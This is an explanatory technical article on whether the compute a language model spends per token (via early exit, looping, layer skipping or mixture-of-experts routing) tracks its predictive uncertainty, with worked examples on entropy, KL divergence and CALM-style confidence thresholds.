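# Does the compute a language model spends on each token track its uncertainty?

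## Tokens, uncertainty and the ways computation can vary

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Most of these models run the same stack of layers for every token, however easy or hard it is to predict. Adaptive computation methods let the amount of work vary from token to token. Engineers want this because it saves time and electricity. Anyone running such a model can also log its compute per token (the number of layers, loop iterations or experts it runs for each token). If models use more compute when they are less certain, that log would be a way to gauge uncertainty with little extra computation.

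There is some evidence that the compute a language model spends on each token tracks its uncertainty. In *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation*, Lv, Sheng and colleagues (2026) converted an existing model so that its compute could vary between tokens. Tokens with higher uncertainty tended to get more compute, while the difficulty of the whole task made almost no difference.

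### From a context to the next token

At each step the model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four tokens. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all four exponentials, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the context and runs the network again. A real vocabulary is much larger, around 150,000 tokens for the Qwen3 models.

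Language models are nearly always transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on the current token alone. In the standard design, even easy tokens go through every layer.

"The same work for every token" is slightly inexact, though. Du, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Token Cost?*, write the number of arithmetic operations for one token as

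c = A + B·p + H

where A is the fixed cost of the layers, H the cost of computing the logits, and p the number of tokens already in the context. The attention part has to compare the new token with all the earlier ones, so the five-thousandth token costs more than the fifth. That growth depends on position and has nothing to do with content. But it does mean that a study counting raw operations will find compute correlating with anything that drifts over the course of a text.

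Du and colleagues took correct solutions to maths and coding problems, written by a model with 72 billion parameters, and had smaller models predict each token from the correct tokens before it. A model with half a billion parameters got 92 to 95% of the tokens right. This overstates how well the small model would do on its own, because every prediction starts from text the large model wrote. When the small model wrote up to 64 tokens from the middle of a solution before the large model took over again, accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points. Even so, most tokens need much less compute than the uniform amount they get, which explains the interest in closing that gap.

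### Entropy and surprisal

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Surprisal concerns the single token x that actually comes next:

s(x) = −log p(x)

Both quantities are measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One bit is about 0.69 nats. Surprisal is also the per-token loss that training minimises.

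Take two distributions over the same four words, one peaked and one flat.

| | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" | Entropy | Surprisal if "all" comes | Surprisal if "your" comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 bits | 0.04 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Flat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

For the peaked case, the sum is 0.97 × 0.044 plus three times 0.01 × 6.64, or 0.24 bits. For the flat case, it is four times 0.25 × 2, or 2 bits. The appendix to *Distribution Prompting* (2025) derives that the maximum for n options is log n, which is 2 bits for four options. The textbook distribution for "So long and thanks for" has 1.75 bits, so it is closer to flat than it looks.

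Entropy is the average surprisal expected if tokens follow the model's probabilities. The two can differ widely on a single token. In the peaked row, the entropy is 0.24 bits, but the surprisal is 6.64 bits if the next token is "your". Entropy can be calculated as soon as the model has made its prediction, whereas surprisal can be calculated only once the next token is known. A mechanism that sets the amount of compute for a prediction cannot use the next token's surprisal, so any link between compute and surprisal must depend on something the model computes before that token is chosen.

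Entropy is very uneven in real text. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B reason through competition maths problems and recorded the entropy at more than a million positions. About half the values were below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672 (presumably in nats; the paper does not give the logarithm's base). Average entropy was high for words that set the direction of an argument, such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", and low for word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. Entropy belongs to the position rather than the word, since the same word can be predictable in one sentence and uncertain in another. But the averages differ so much between kinds of token that a mechanism which merely recognised code would appear, on a scatter plot, to respond to uncertainty.

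Entropy also doesn't show why a distribution is flat. The text may have many reasonable continuations at that point, or the model may have missed something, and more computation could help only in the second case.

### Distance from a teacher

Some adaptive models learn by imitating a reference model, the teacher. The usual measure of how far the imitator, or student, still is from the teacher is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's, it is

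D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log (pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. The teacher-student gap is this divergence or an estimate of it.

Computing the divergence exactly requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) describes as too resource-intensive for training. A common shortcut uses only the token that the student sampled and takes the difference of the two log probabilities, log p(x) − log q(x). Averaged over the student's own draws, this difference equals the divergence exactly, but its value for a single draw can be higher or lower.

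Suppose the student has the flat distribution above and the teacher has the textbook one (0.44, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08). The divergence is 0.29 bits. The one-token difference is −0.82 if the student draws "all", −0.40 for "the", +0.74 for "your" and +1.64 for "that". Half the draws give a negative estimate of a quantity that cannot be negative, and the standard deviation, 0.97 bits, is more than three times the divergence itself. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) prove in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that replacing each one-token difference with the exact divergence at that step leaves the average unchanged and never increases the variance. Lv and colleagues used the one-token difference in their per-token analysis, so part of the scatter in their plot is sampling noise. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) subtracts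 the student from the teacher, so the gap has the opposite sign in its plots.

### Four ways to vary the work

With early exit, a model predicts a token from an intermediate layer and skips the later layers. It typically runs a confidence test after some or all layers to determine when to stop.

A looped model applies the same block of layers several times to each token. A small trained layer, called the halting head, can output the probability of stopping after each pass, so some tokens get two passes and others four.

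In layer skipping, a token bypasses some layers but still passes through later ones. A small trained component at each layer determines whether the token skips that layer.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has layers that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Compute varies between tokens if the model can run more experts for some tokens than for others.

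Papers use the terms "early exit" and "layer skipping" inconsistently. *River-LLM* (2026) treats layer skipping as a form of early exit, while *What Layers When* (2025) treats the two as separate. Separating them is more useful for studying uncertainty, because a confidence test for early exit measures something close to uncertainty directly, while a learned decision to skip layers may not.

The component that makes such learned decisions is a router. It takes the token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network, and computes a score for each available option. In top-k selection the model runs the k options with the highest scores. For an MoE layer with hidden state h, Lv and colleagues write the output as

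y(h) = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h)

where the sum covers only the selected experts, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(h) is the weight that the router gives it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models they converted, has 128 experts in each such layer and runs 8. Tokens differ in which 8 they use, but every token uses 8, so the ordinary design is selective without being adaptive.

A mixture-of-experts model can vary its compute per token if its pool includes zero experts, which compute nothing. If a token's eight slots go to five ordinary experts and three zero experts, the zero-expert ratio is 3/8. A higher ratio means less compute, so if compute rises with uncertainty, the ratio falls as uncertainty rises.

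### Measuring whether two things go together

Compute per token is often a small whole number and entropy is mostly close to zero, so a straight line describes their relationship poorly. Researchers therefore tend to use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order. It is the ordinary correlation between the tokens' ranks by entropy and their ranks by compute, with tied tokens sharing the average of their ranks. The coefficient is +1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if five tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3 bits and use 8, 14, 12, 20 and 32 layers, their compute ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. Only one neighbouring pair is out of order, and the coefficient is 0.9. Coefficients in real data are usually far lower, and a value of 0.3 means that one ranking accounts for only 9% of the variance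 in the other.

A partial rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree after accounting for other variables. To compute it, one predicts both rankings from the ranks of the control variables, subtracts the predictions and correlates the residuals. Du and colleagues ranked words by the size of the smallest model in a family that could reproduce them, then compared the rankings from two separately developed families, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2. The correlation was 0.32 after controlling for position and for the word's surprisal under two models. Also controlling for word frequency and a rough entropy (computed from little more than the twenty likeliest tokens) lowered it only to 0.30. Compute here means the size of the model a word needs, not the amount of computation an adaptive model spends on it. But the result suggests that words differ in their demands in ways that entropy and surprisal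 don't capture, and that an adaptive model could respond to these differences.

### Three claims inside one question

To say that compute tracks uncertainty can mean any of three things, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. Compute correlates with uncertainty across tokens.
2. The correlation survives controls for position, type of token and compute budget.
3. Compute carries information that entropy does not, so that someone who already has the entropy still learns something from it.

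Position and token type are obvious confounders, because attention takes more compute later in a sequence and code has low entropy. The compute budget is easier to overlook. Designers usually set a target for average compute, either with a threshold or with a penalty during training; Lv and colleagues set theirs so that about half of all expert slots would go to zero experts. If an analyst pools tokens from runs with different targets, compute will correlate with whatever else differs between the runs. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic concern that nobody can observe the true difficulty of a token in ordinary prose, so a correlation found there may be incidental and hard to check.

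The compute log would be worth keeping if it provided information beyond entropy, which can already be calculated from the model's output with almost no extra compute. A compute count that only reproduced entropy more coarsely would be of little use as a gauge, however strongly the two correlated.

It also matters whether a correlation between compute and uncertainty was built in by design or emerged from training. It is built in when the rule that sets the compute takes a measure of uncertainty as its input. For example, an early-exit model that stops once its top probability passes a threshold will use more compute on uncertain tokens, so finding the correlation there is unsurprising. In Lv and colleagues' model, the correlation emerged from training. High-entropy tokens tend to get more experts, even though the router receives a hidden state but no entropy value, and the training loss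 has no entropy term.

The relation is emergent in that the routing rule doesn't specify it, but the training objective encourages it. That model's training loss rewards agreement with the teacher and separately pushes routing towards zero experts, and Lv and colleagues suggest that the reward for agreement outweighs that push where the teacher-student gap is large. Such a relation could weaken with different training data or a different penalty, whereas a threshold rule ties compute to its own confidence score even when that score is wrong.

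## When extra computation should follow uncertainty, and when it should not

Extra computation is worthwhile only where it improves the prediction, and it cannot remove uncertainty that comes from the text itself. The best way to distribute compute is therefore to give more to uncertain tokens in some cases but not in others, and a short derivation shows which.

### The part of the loss that compute can lower

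Let p be the true distribution of the next token, meaning how often each token would come next if the same context occurred many times. Let q be the model's prediction after c units of compute, where a unit could be one layer or one pass through a loop. (In the earlier formula for the teacher-student gap, p was the student and q the teacher.) The expected loss is the model's surprisal averaged over tokens drawn from p. Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢ log pᵢ splits it into two terms:

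−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text at that point. It doesn't depend on c, so it is the irreducible uncertainty. D(p‖q), the divergence between the true distribution and the predicted one, is the reducible uncertainty and the only term that compute can change.

Now let each unit of compute cost λ bits. An ideal allocator chooses c for each token to minimise

H(p) + D(p‖q) + λc

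H(p) is the same for every c, so it doesn't affect the decision. The allocator should run another unit of computation if that unit lowers D(p‖q) by more than λ, and stop otherwise. This policy is best as long as each unit lowers D(p‖q) by less than the one before.

A fixed budget leads to the same rule. If the last unit of computation used on one token reduced the loss by 0.1 bits, and one more unit on another token would reduce it by 0.5, moving the unit lowers the total loss by 0.4 bits. In the best allocation, no such move would lower the loss further, so the same minimum gain per unit applies to every token, and the size of the budget determines that minimum.

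In *CODA*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to whole answers. Their model should keep writing as long as the gain in its chance of being correct is worth the extra tokens. They conclude that harder questions should get longer answers by assuming that extra tokens help at least as much on a hard question as on an easy one. That assumption can easily fail for single tokens, because a token can be hard to predict and extra computation may not improve the prediction at all.

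### Three tokens

Take a predictable word ending, the result of a fair coin flip and the answer to a sum. The model gives heads and tails half each from the start, and as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out with the same example, no further context or training data would improve on 50%. For the sum, the model starts with eight equally likely candidates and has all but settled on one after six steps. These invented figures give the expected loss in bits:

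| Extra steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Coin flip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 3.00 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

If an extra step is taken only when it reduces the loss by more than 0.1 bits, the word ending gets no extra steps, since the first would save only 0.03 bits. The coin flip gets none either. The sum gets all six, because even the sixth saves 0.13 bits, while a seventh could save at most 0.02. The total loss is 0.06 + 1 + 0.02 = 1.08 bits. Giving each token two steps would use the same compute but leave a total loss of 2.52 bits.

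To compare this allocation with entropy, let the model's entropy equal its expected loss at every step. That holds on average for a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the actual frequencies. Before the extra steps, the entropies are 0.06, 1 and 3 bits, and the rank correlation with compute is 0.87. Afterwards the sum has the lowest entropy of the three and the coin flip the highest, so compute and output entropy have a correlation of −0.87. The price matters too:

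| Price per step | Steps for the sum | Its final entropy | Correlation with early entropy | Correlation with output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 bits | 2 | 1.50 bits | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 bits | 3 | 0.90 bits | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.1 bits | 6 | 0.02 bits | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The allocator is ideal in every row. When the penalty on compute is high, it leaves the sum half finished and the answer uncertain. When the penalty is low, it finishes the sum, which removes the uncertainty that justified the extra compute. The correlation between compute and output entropy could therefore be positive, negative or zero, and none of these results would show whether the model allocates compute well.

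Computation seems to be about as unevenly spread across tokens in real text as in the example. When Du and colleagues assigned each token to the smallest model that reproduced it, the tenth of tokens assigned the most computation accounted for 64 to 80% of the estimated operations. But a large model had generated the reference text by sampling, so where several continuations were reasonable, whether another model's top choice matched was partly chance. Some of those tokens may therefore have been random picks among reasonable options.

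*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) comes closer to measuring the gain itself (starting loss minus final loss), in a model that runs six loops on every token. The loops removed 0.49 nats from the tenth of tokens with the lowest starting loss and 5.02 nats from the tenth with the highest. Some of that difference is arithmetic, because a token with a higher starting loss has more loss to remove. The loops also removed more loss from rare tokens than from punctuation (3.39 nats against 1.92), but a smaller share of their starting loss (42% against 67%). The allocator uses the absolute gain, so it would favour the rare tokens even though more of their loss remains.

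### Low entropy and settled predictions

In a calibrated model, early entropy limits how much loss extra computation can remove on average, so there is little to gain on tokens with low entropy. High entropy allows a larger gain but doesn't guarantee one. A sum narrowed to two equally likely answers and a fair coin flip both have 1 bit of entropy, but a few more steps of computation would remove it only for the sum.

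Researchers can measure entropy partway through a network by passing an intermediate state through the output layer (the logit lens). *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) looks for the depth at which this entropy collapses below a threshold. It proves that if an intermediate layer gives one token a probability of at least 1 − ε, the entropy there is at most H(ε) + ε log(V − 1), where H(ε) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities ε and 1 − ε, and V is the vocabulary size. For ε = 0.01 and 150,000 tokens, this bound is 0.25 bits. A model that stopped at the collapse would handle the word ending and the sum well, but the entropy on the coin flip never falls below 1 bit, so the model would run every layer without benefit.

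Stopping when the prediction settles avoids this waste. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, compares a looped model's output after each pass with its output after the previous one, and stops a token when the divergence between them is small. This has a close connection to the ideal rule. If the next token really follows the newer prediction q′, the expected gain over the older prediction q is

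Σ q′ᵢ log (q′ᵢ / qᵢ) = D(q′‖q)

which is exactly the divergence that Logan's test computes. The coin flip would stop after a single comparison. The test looks backwards, though, at the gain from the pass just completed, and it assumes that the newer prediction is right.

In Logan's experiment, the test matched the quality of running eight passes on every token while using an average of 4.94. A small trained router needed 7.99. The experiment used one training run of a model with 57 million parameters. It counted passes rather than time, because the test software still ran every token to full depth and discarded the extra passes.

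### The value of a computation

The idea of computing only while it helps is much older than language models. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson proposed in 1968 that a decision-maker could choose computations by how much they are expected to improve the decision, and I. J. Good independently suggested controlling chess search this way. Russell and Wefald developed the idea into a theory of rational metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. The standard reference for the theory is their *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

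The theory centers on the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in decision quality from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the whole sequence of computations. The agent should stop when no computation has positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this condition to language models. For next-token prediction, the decision is the distribution the model outputs, and its quality is the negative of the expected loss.

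The words "continuing optimally" matter when the loss falls only after several steps. Suppose a sum needs three steps, and its loss stays at 3 bits until the third, when it falls to zero. If each step carries a penalty of 0.1 bits, an allocator that looks one step ahead stops immediately, because the first step doesn't reduce the loss. Running all three steps would reduce the loss by 3 bits for a total penalty of 0.3 bits. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favours computing, the optimal policy computes too, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late.

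They also show that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For a token this becomes

steps ≤ D(p‖q₀) / λ

where q₀ is the prediction before any extra steps. The savings have to cover the price of every step, and they cannot add up to more than the reducible uncertainty at the start. At 0.1 bits per step, the sum can justify at most 30 steps and the coin flip none. The actual number depends on how quickly the steps pay off. If one step removed all 3 bits, the sum would need one step instead of six. Even an ideal compute log is therefore an imperfect measure of reducible uncertainty, because it also reflects how many steps the answer takes.

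### Missing knowledge and unfinished work

Statisticians call the irreducible part aleatoric uncertainty and the part that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the usual decomposition of the entropy of a prediction y for an input x:

H(y | x) = H(y | x, θ) + I(y; θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, which the training data don't fully determine. The first term is the average entropy of the predictions from plausible parameter settings. The second, the mutual information, measures how much those predictions disagree. For a coin flip, if every plausible model gives heads a 50% probability, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0. If half the models are certain of heads and the other half are certain of tails, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. The combined prediction gives heads a 50% probability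 in both cases, so its entropy alone doesn't distinguish them.

On real tokens, entropy seems to reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which compute can't remove, more than epistemic uncertainty. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) estimates both with an ensemble of models and finds that aleatoric uncertainty correlates more strongly with output entropy than with the loss, while epistemic uncertainty correlates more strongly with the loss.

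Extra computation can reduce only some epistemic uncertainty. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) gives the example "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation. A model that never learned the fact may gain nothing from extra layers, although more training would help. Extra layers may help with a sum, which requires only further work on information already in the context. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) reports that, in experiments with the looped model Ouro, looped and ordinary models stored about the same amount of knowledge, roughly 2 bits per parameter, but looping made models much better at combining facts. So D(p‖q) can level off well above zero as computation increases, and the allocator should ignore whatever remains at that point. The average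 loss of Logan's model levelled off in this way, falling from 3.80 nats after one pass to 3.20 after eight, and it was still 3.20 after 32.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden state reveals which kind of uncertainty it has. Using LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters, they selected tokens on which the small model's entropy fell within a narrow band. The large model was almost certain on some of these tokens and about as uncertain as the small one on others. A simple classifier using only the small model's hidden state distinguished the two groups with an AUC above 0.9. The AUC is the chance that the classifier correctly ranks a random pair, one from each group, so guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out intermediate cases made the task easier, but the result still shows that the hidden state contained information about reducible uncertainty that the entropy value lacked.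 A router reads the same kind of state, so it could in principle allocate compute better than an entropy threshold.

### A teacher in place of the truth

Since nobody can observe p for ordinary prose, Ahdritz and colleagues let a larger model stand in for it, and distillation does something similar with a teacher. Writing t for the teacher's distribution, the student's loss against the teacher is

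−Σ tᵢ log qᵢ = H(t) + D(t‖q)

The teacher's entropy now corresponds to the irreducible uncertainty, and the teacher-student gap to the reducible uncertainty. With the flat student and the textbook teacher from the previous section, the loss of 2 bits splits into 1.75 bits of teacher entropy and a gap of 0.25 bits. (The gap was 0.29 bits there because the student came first in the divergence.) An allocator trained this way should spend compute where doing so narrows the gap. Lv and colleagues explain their zero experts in essentially the same way.

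The gap and the student's entropy often don't match. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) sorted tokens by both and found that 3 to 15% had low student entropy but a large gap, meaning that the student was confident and the teacher disagreed. An allocator that used only entropy would skip these tokens. However, Xu and colleagues corrected the student by training it, so their result doesn't show that running it for longer on these tokens would help.

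The substitution fails where the teacher is wrong or ignorant. Suppose only one continuation is correct, and the student gives it 90% and one other token 10%, while the teacher gives each 50%. The gap between teacher and student is 0.74 bits. If extra compute closes that gap, it makes the prediction worse, raising the student's true loss from 0.15 bits to 1 bit. The teacher's ignorance is also mistaken for irreducible uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their labels, since their large model has gaps in its knowledge too.

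*When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a teacher's entropy reveals such problems. The teacher was Qwen3-4B with the correct answer in its prompt, and the student was the same model without it. At positions where the teacher gave substantial probability to several tokens, the researchers forced the student to continue from each one and checked whether it still reached the right answer. Measures of local uncertainty, including the teacher's entropy, barely separated harmless alternatives from those that led the student to a wrong answer, with AUCs of at most 0.57. The comparison had only 8 harmful cases against 271 harmless ones, and it covered only positions where entropy was already high, which made it harder for entropy to distinguish them. The result still suggests that high teacher entropy is a poor guide to whether a position has several acceptable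 continuations.

### Real routers and the ideal

One objection is that no trained router carries out this calculation. A router has no access to p and must decide before the gain from the next step is known. Its training also may not reward good stopping decisions. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained models with a limit of eight iterations per token. In a model with 370 million parameters, the halting head predicted an average of 3.74 iterations, but the model ran 7.76 under the usual stopping rule. The training loss scored a blend of all the iterations, not the single iteration at which a token stops.

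The objection is right about routers, but the marginal rule is a standard for judging them, not a description of how they work. Some designers also train towards it directly. Zhu and colleagues, for example, trained Ouro's exit gate to continue while another loop lowers the loss by enough. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that no real system can be perfectly rational, and proposed judging an agent against the best program its machine could run. Similarly, a router should be judged against the best allocation that any router of its size could make from the same hidden state.

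Comparing models that run a fixed number of iterations can also show how little there is to gain from varying that number by token. Wu, Heo and Tan trained one 140-million-parameter model to run three iterations on every token and another to run eight. The three-iteration model was worse by only about 0.02 bits per byte of text. A halting head that averages three iterations could therefore improve on it by roughly that much at most, however well it distributed the iterations across tokens.

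## Early exit: computation set by a confidence threshold

In early exit, a confidence threshold makes compute depend on the model's uncertainty by design. The evidence is mixed on whether high confidence partway through the network is a good reason to stop.

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced CALM, the best-known version of early exit. The method is old and the models it was tested on are small by current standards, but many later methods build on it. The main experiments used a T5 model, in which an encoder processes the input and an eight-layer decoder generates the output. Only the decoder exits early.

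### When CALM stops

After each layer, CALM computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold λ, the model outputs that layer's most likely token. Otherwise it runs the next layer, up to the eighth and last, which outputs a token regardless of its score. Ordinary training prepares only the last layer to predict tokens, so Schuster and colleagues trained every layer to do so, with more weight on the later ones.

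They tried three confidence scores:

- The softmax response is the probability of the likeliest token minus that of the runner-up.
- Hidden-state saturation is the cosine similarity between the token's hidden states after this layer and after the previous one. It is high when the layer changed little.
- The exit classifier is a small linear layer that reads the hidden state. It learns to predict whether this layer's top token matches the last layer's.

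Suppose the model is continuing "So long and thanks for" with the softmax response and a threshold of 0.75. With these invented probabilities, it stops after layer 5:

| Layer | "all" | "the" | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.12 | continue |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.04 | continue |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.37 | continue |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.70 | continue |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.84 | output "all" |

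Layers 6 to 8 never run. A threshold of 0.3 would skip two more layers, while a threshold of 0.1 would stop the model at layer 1, where it would output "the". Layer 2 already ranks "all" first, so the next three layers only raise the model's confidence in that word.

CALM can also lower the threshold as the output grows, because an early mistake affects more of the text that follows. At position t of at most N tokens, the threshold is

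λₜ = 0.9λ + 0.1·exp(−τt/N)

where τ sets how fast it falls. With τ = 4, the value Schuster and colleagues used for summaries and translations, the threshold in the example falls from 0.775 at the start to about 0.68 at the end. The same sequence of predictions would then take five layers early in the output and four near the end. An analysis of such a compute log has to control for position, because the rule itself depends on it.

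### The missing keys and values

Attention at each layer needs a key and a value for every earlier token, two vectors computed from that token's hidden state. A token that exits after layer 5 has no hidden states for the deeper layers, but the next token may use those layers. CALM copies the exited token's last hidden state to the deeper layers and computes the missing keys and values from the copy.

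To test this shortcut, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the last layer's. On news summaries, the oracle used an average of 1.53 of the eight layers per token. Its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 for the full model. Copying the keys and values instead of the hidden state cut the score to 23.02. The oracle shows how much compute a perfect confidence score could save, but it isn't usable in practice because it requires the last layer's top token in advance.

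Copying works less well in larger models and on longer texts. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (Bae, Ko and colleagues, 2023) repeated the oracle test on other models. The loss on dialogue summaries was 0.67 points for a small T5 and 1.24 for a large one. On summaries of several news articles at once, which are much longer, a LongT5 model's score dropped from 37.62 to 29.63.

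Their own system, FREE, has only two exits, one after a fixed number of early layers and one at the end. It sets aside the tokens that exit early until some token needs full depth, then runs the deeper layers on all of them in parallel. This gives the exited tokens real keys and values, but most of them eventually go through every layer. FREE therefore saves time more than arithmetic, and a token's exit depth doesn't measure how much computation it received.

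### Choosing the threshold, and the savings

CALM sets its threshold by a statistical test on whole outputs. The user chooses a tolerance δ for how far the output may differ, on average, from the full model's. The procedure then tries thresholds from high to low on n calibration prompts and measures the average difference Ê for each. As long as Ê is below δ, the quantity

exp(−2n(δ − Ê)²)

bounds the chance of seeing so small a difference if the threshold were in fact too low. The procedure stops when this value exceeds 0.05 and keeps the last threshold that passed. With 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, an average difference of 0.05 gives 0.007 and passes, while 0.08 gives 0.45 and fails. (Schuster and colleagues used a somewhat tighter bound in practice.) The guarantee covers the average over similar prompts and doesn't apply to any single token.

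At a tolerance of 0.1, CALM used this many decoder layers per token, with these speedups:

| Confidence score | News summaries | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 5.73 layers, 1.41× | 3.35 layers, 2.01× | 1.65 layers, 1.63× |
| Hidden-state saturation | 8.00 layers, 1.00× | 7.68 layers, 1.00× | 2.00 layers, 1.68× |
| Exit classifier | 7.16 layers, 1.42× | 5.50 layers, 2.05× | 2.59 layers, 1.10× |

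The largest speedup was 3.53×, on summaries, under a looser criterion that compared outputs with reference summaries. The model ran the fewest layers with the softmax response, but computing probabilities for the whole vocabulary after each layer takes a lot of compute. On summaries, this more than doubled the decoder's arithmetic, and decoding was faster only because much of that work can run in parallel. Counting layers would therefore suggest that the model had saved compute even though it performed more operations.

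Schuster and colleagues also compared the scores with a uniform policy that runs the same number of layers on every token. Using the softmax response skipped more than half of the layers on all three tasks with only a minor loss of quality. Hidden-state saturation often did worse than the uniform policy, so varying compute between tokens doesn't help by itself.

Average depth is hard to compare across tasks, because the best threshold varies so much that it could account for the entire difference. Bae and colleagues looked for the threshold that gave the lowest latency while losing about 5% of the full model's performance. It was 0 for question answering, 0.5 for news summaries and 1 for translation.

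### Confidence, agreement and being right

The exit rule makes depth follow confidence by design, so experiments have to establish whether a middle layer's high-confidence predictions usually match the last layer's, and whether the last layer's predictions are correct.

The choice of score matters because the gap and the entropy can rank the same two predictions in opposite orders. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the gap is 0 and the entropy is 1 bit. If one token has a probability of 0.3 and seventy others have 0.01 each, the gap is 0.29 and the entropy is 5.2 bits. The second prediction is therefore more confident under the gap rule, even though its entropy is higher.

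Valade (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding*, added four early exits to each of six Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and trained the exits to imitate the full model's probabilities without human labels. Valade then compared entropy, the top probability and the gap between the top two probabilities as measures of confidence. Entropy separated correct from incorrect predictions best in every model.

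Confidence seems to predict agreement with the full model. Bae and colleagues found that the early exit's confidence was mostly near 1 when its prediction matched the full model's and near 0 when it didn't. Valade set entropy thresholds so that 90% of exiting tokens in a calibration set matched the full model's choice. He then had the early exits draft text for the full model to check, and the full model accepted 88.8% of the drafted tokens, close to the target.

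Valade initialized some exits as copies of the model's final output layer, and these tended to be overconfident even when wrong. Exits initialized with random weights learned to produce high-entropy outputs when uncertain. The same threshold rule could therefore assign quite different amounts of compute to the same tokens on the same underlying model, depending on how the exits were initialized.

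An early exit can agree with the full model and still be wrong. The full 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model scores 57.1% on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, so an exit that always agreed with it would still get 43% of the questions wrong. Disagreeing with the full model can even help, since the two smallest Pythia models improved on some benchmarks when they exited early. A shallow exit in these systems is evidence that more layers wouldn't change the token, which is different from evidence that the token is correct.

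### Why calibration isn't enough

*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) warns that overconfident exits make a model stop too soon and lose accuracy. *SQUAD* (2026), which combines several early-exit networks, describes confidence thresholds as often unreliable because of this overconfidence. The obvious remedy is to calibrate each exit so that its confidence matches how often it is right.

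Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* that calibration can't be enough. Calibration concerns whether the current prediction is right, but the decision to stop also depends on whether a later layer would do better. They say the ideal rule is to stop if the current prediction is correct or no later exit would be correct. A well-calibrated exit gives low confidence on an input that the network will never get right, and so sends it through every layer. An unpredictable outcome, such as a coin flip, causes the same waste, but these inputs have a correct answer that the network can't find.

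They also prove that if every exit gave the true probabilities for every input, all the exits would be identical and the network would need only the first. Early exit is useful only because the early layers make errors that later layers can correct.

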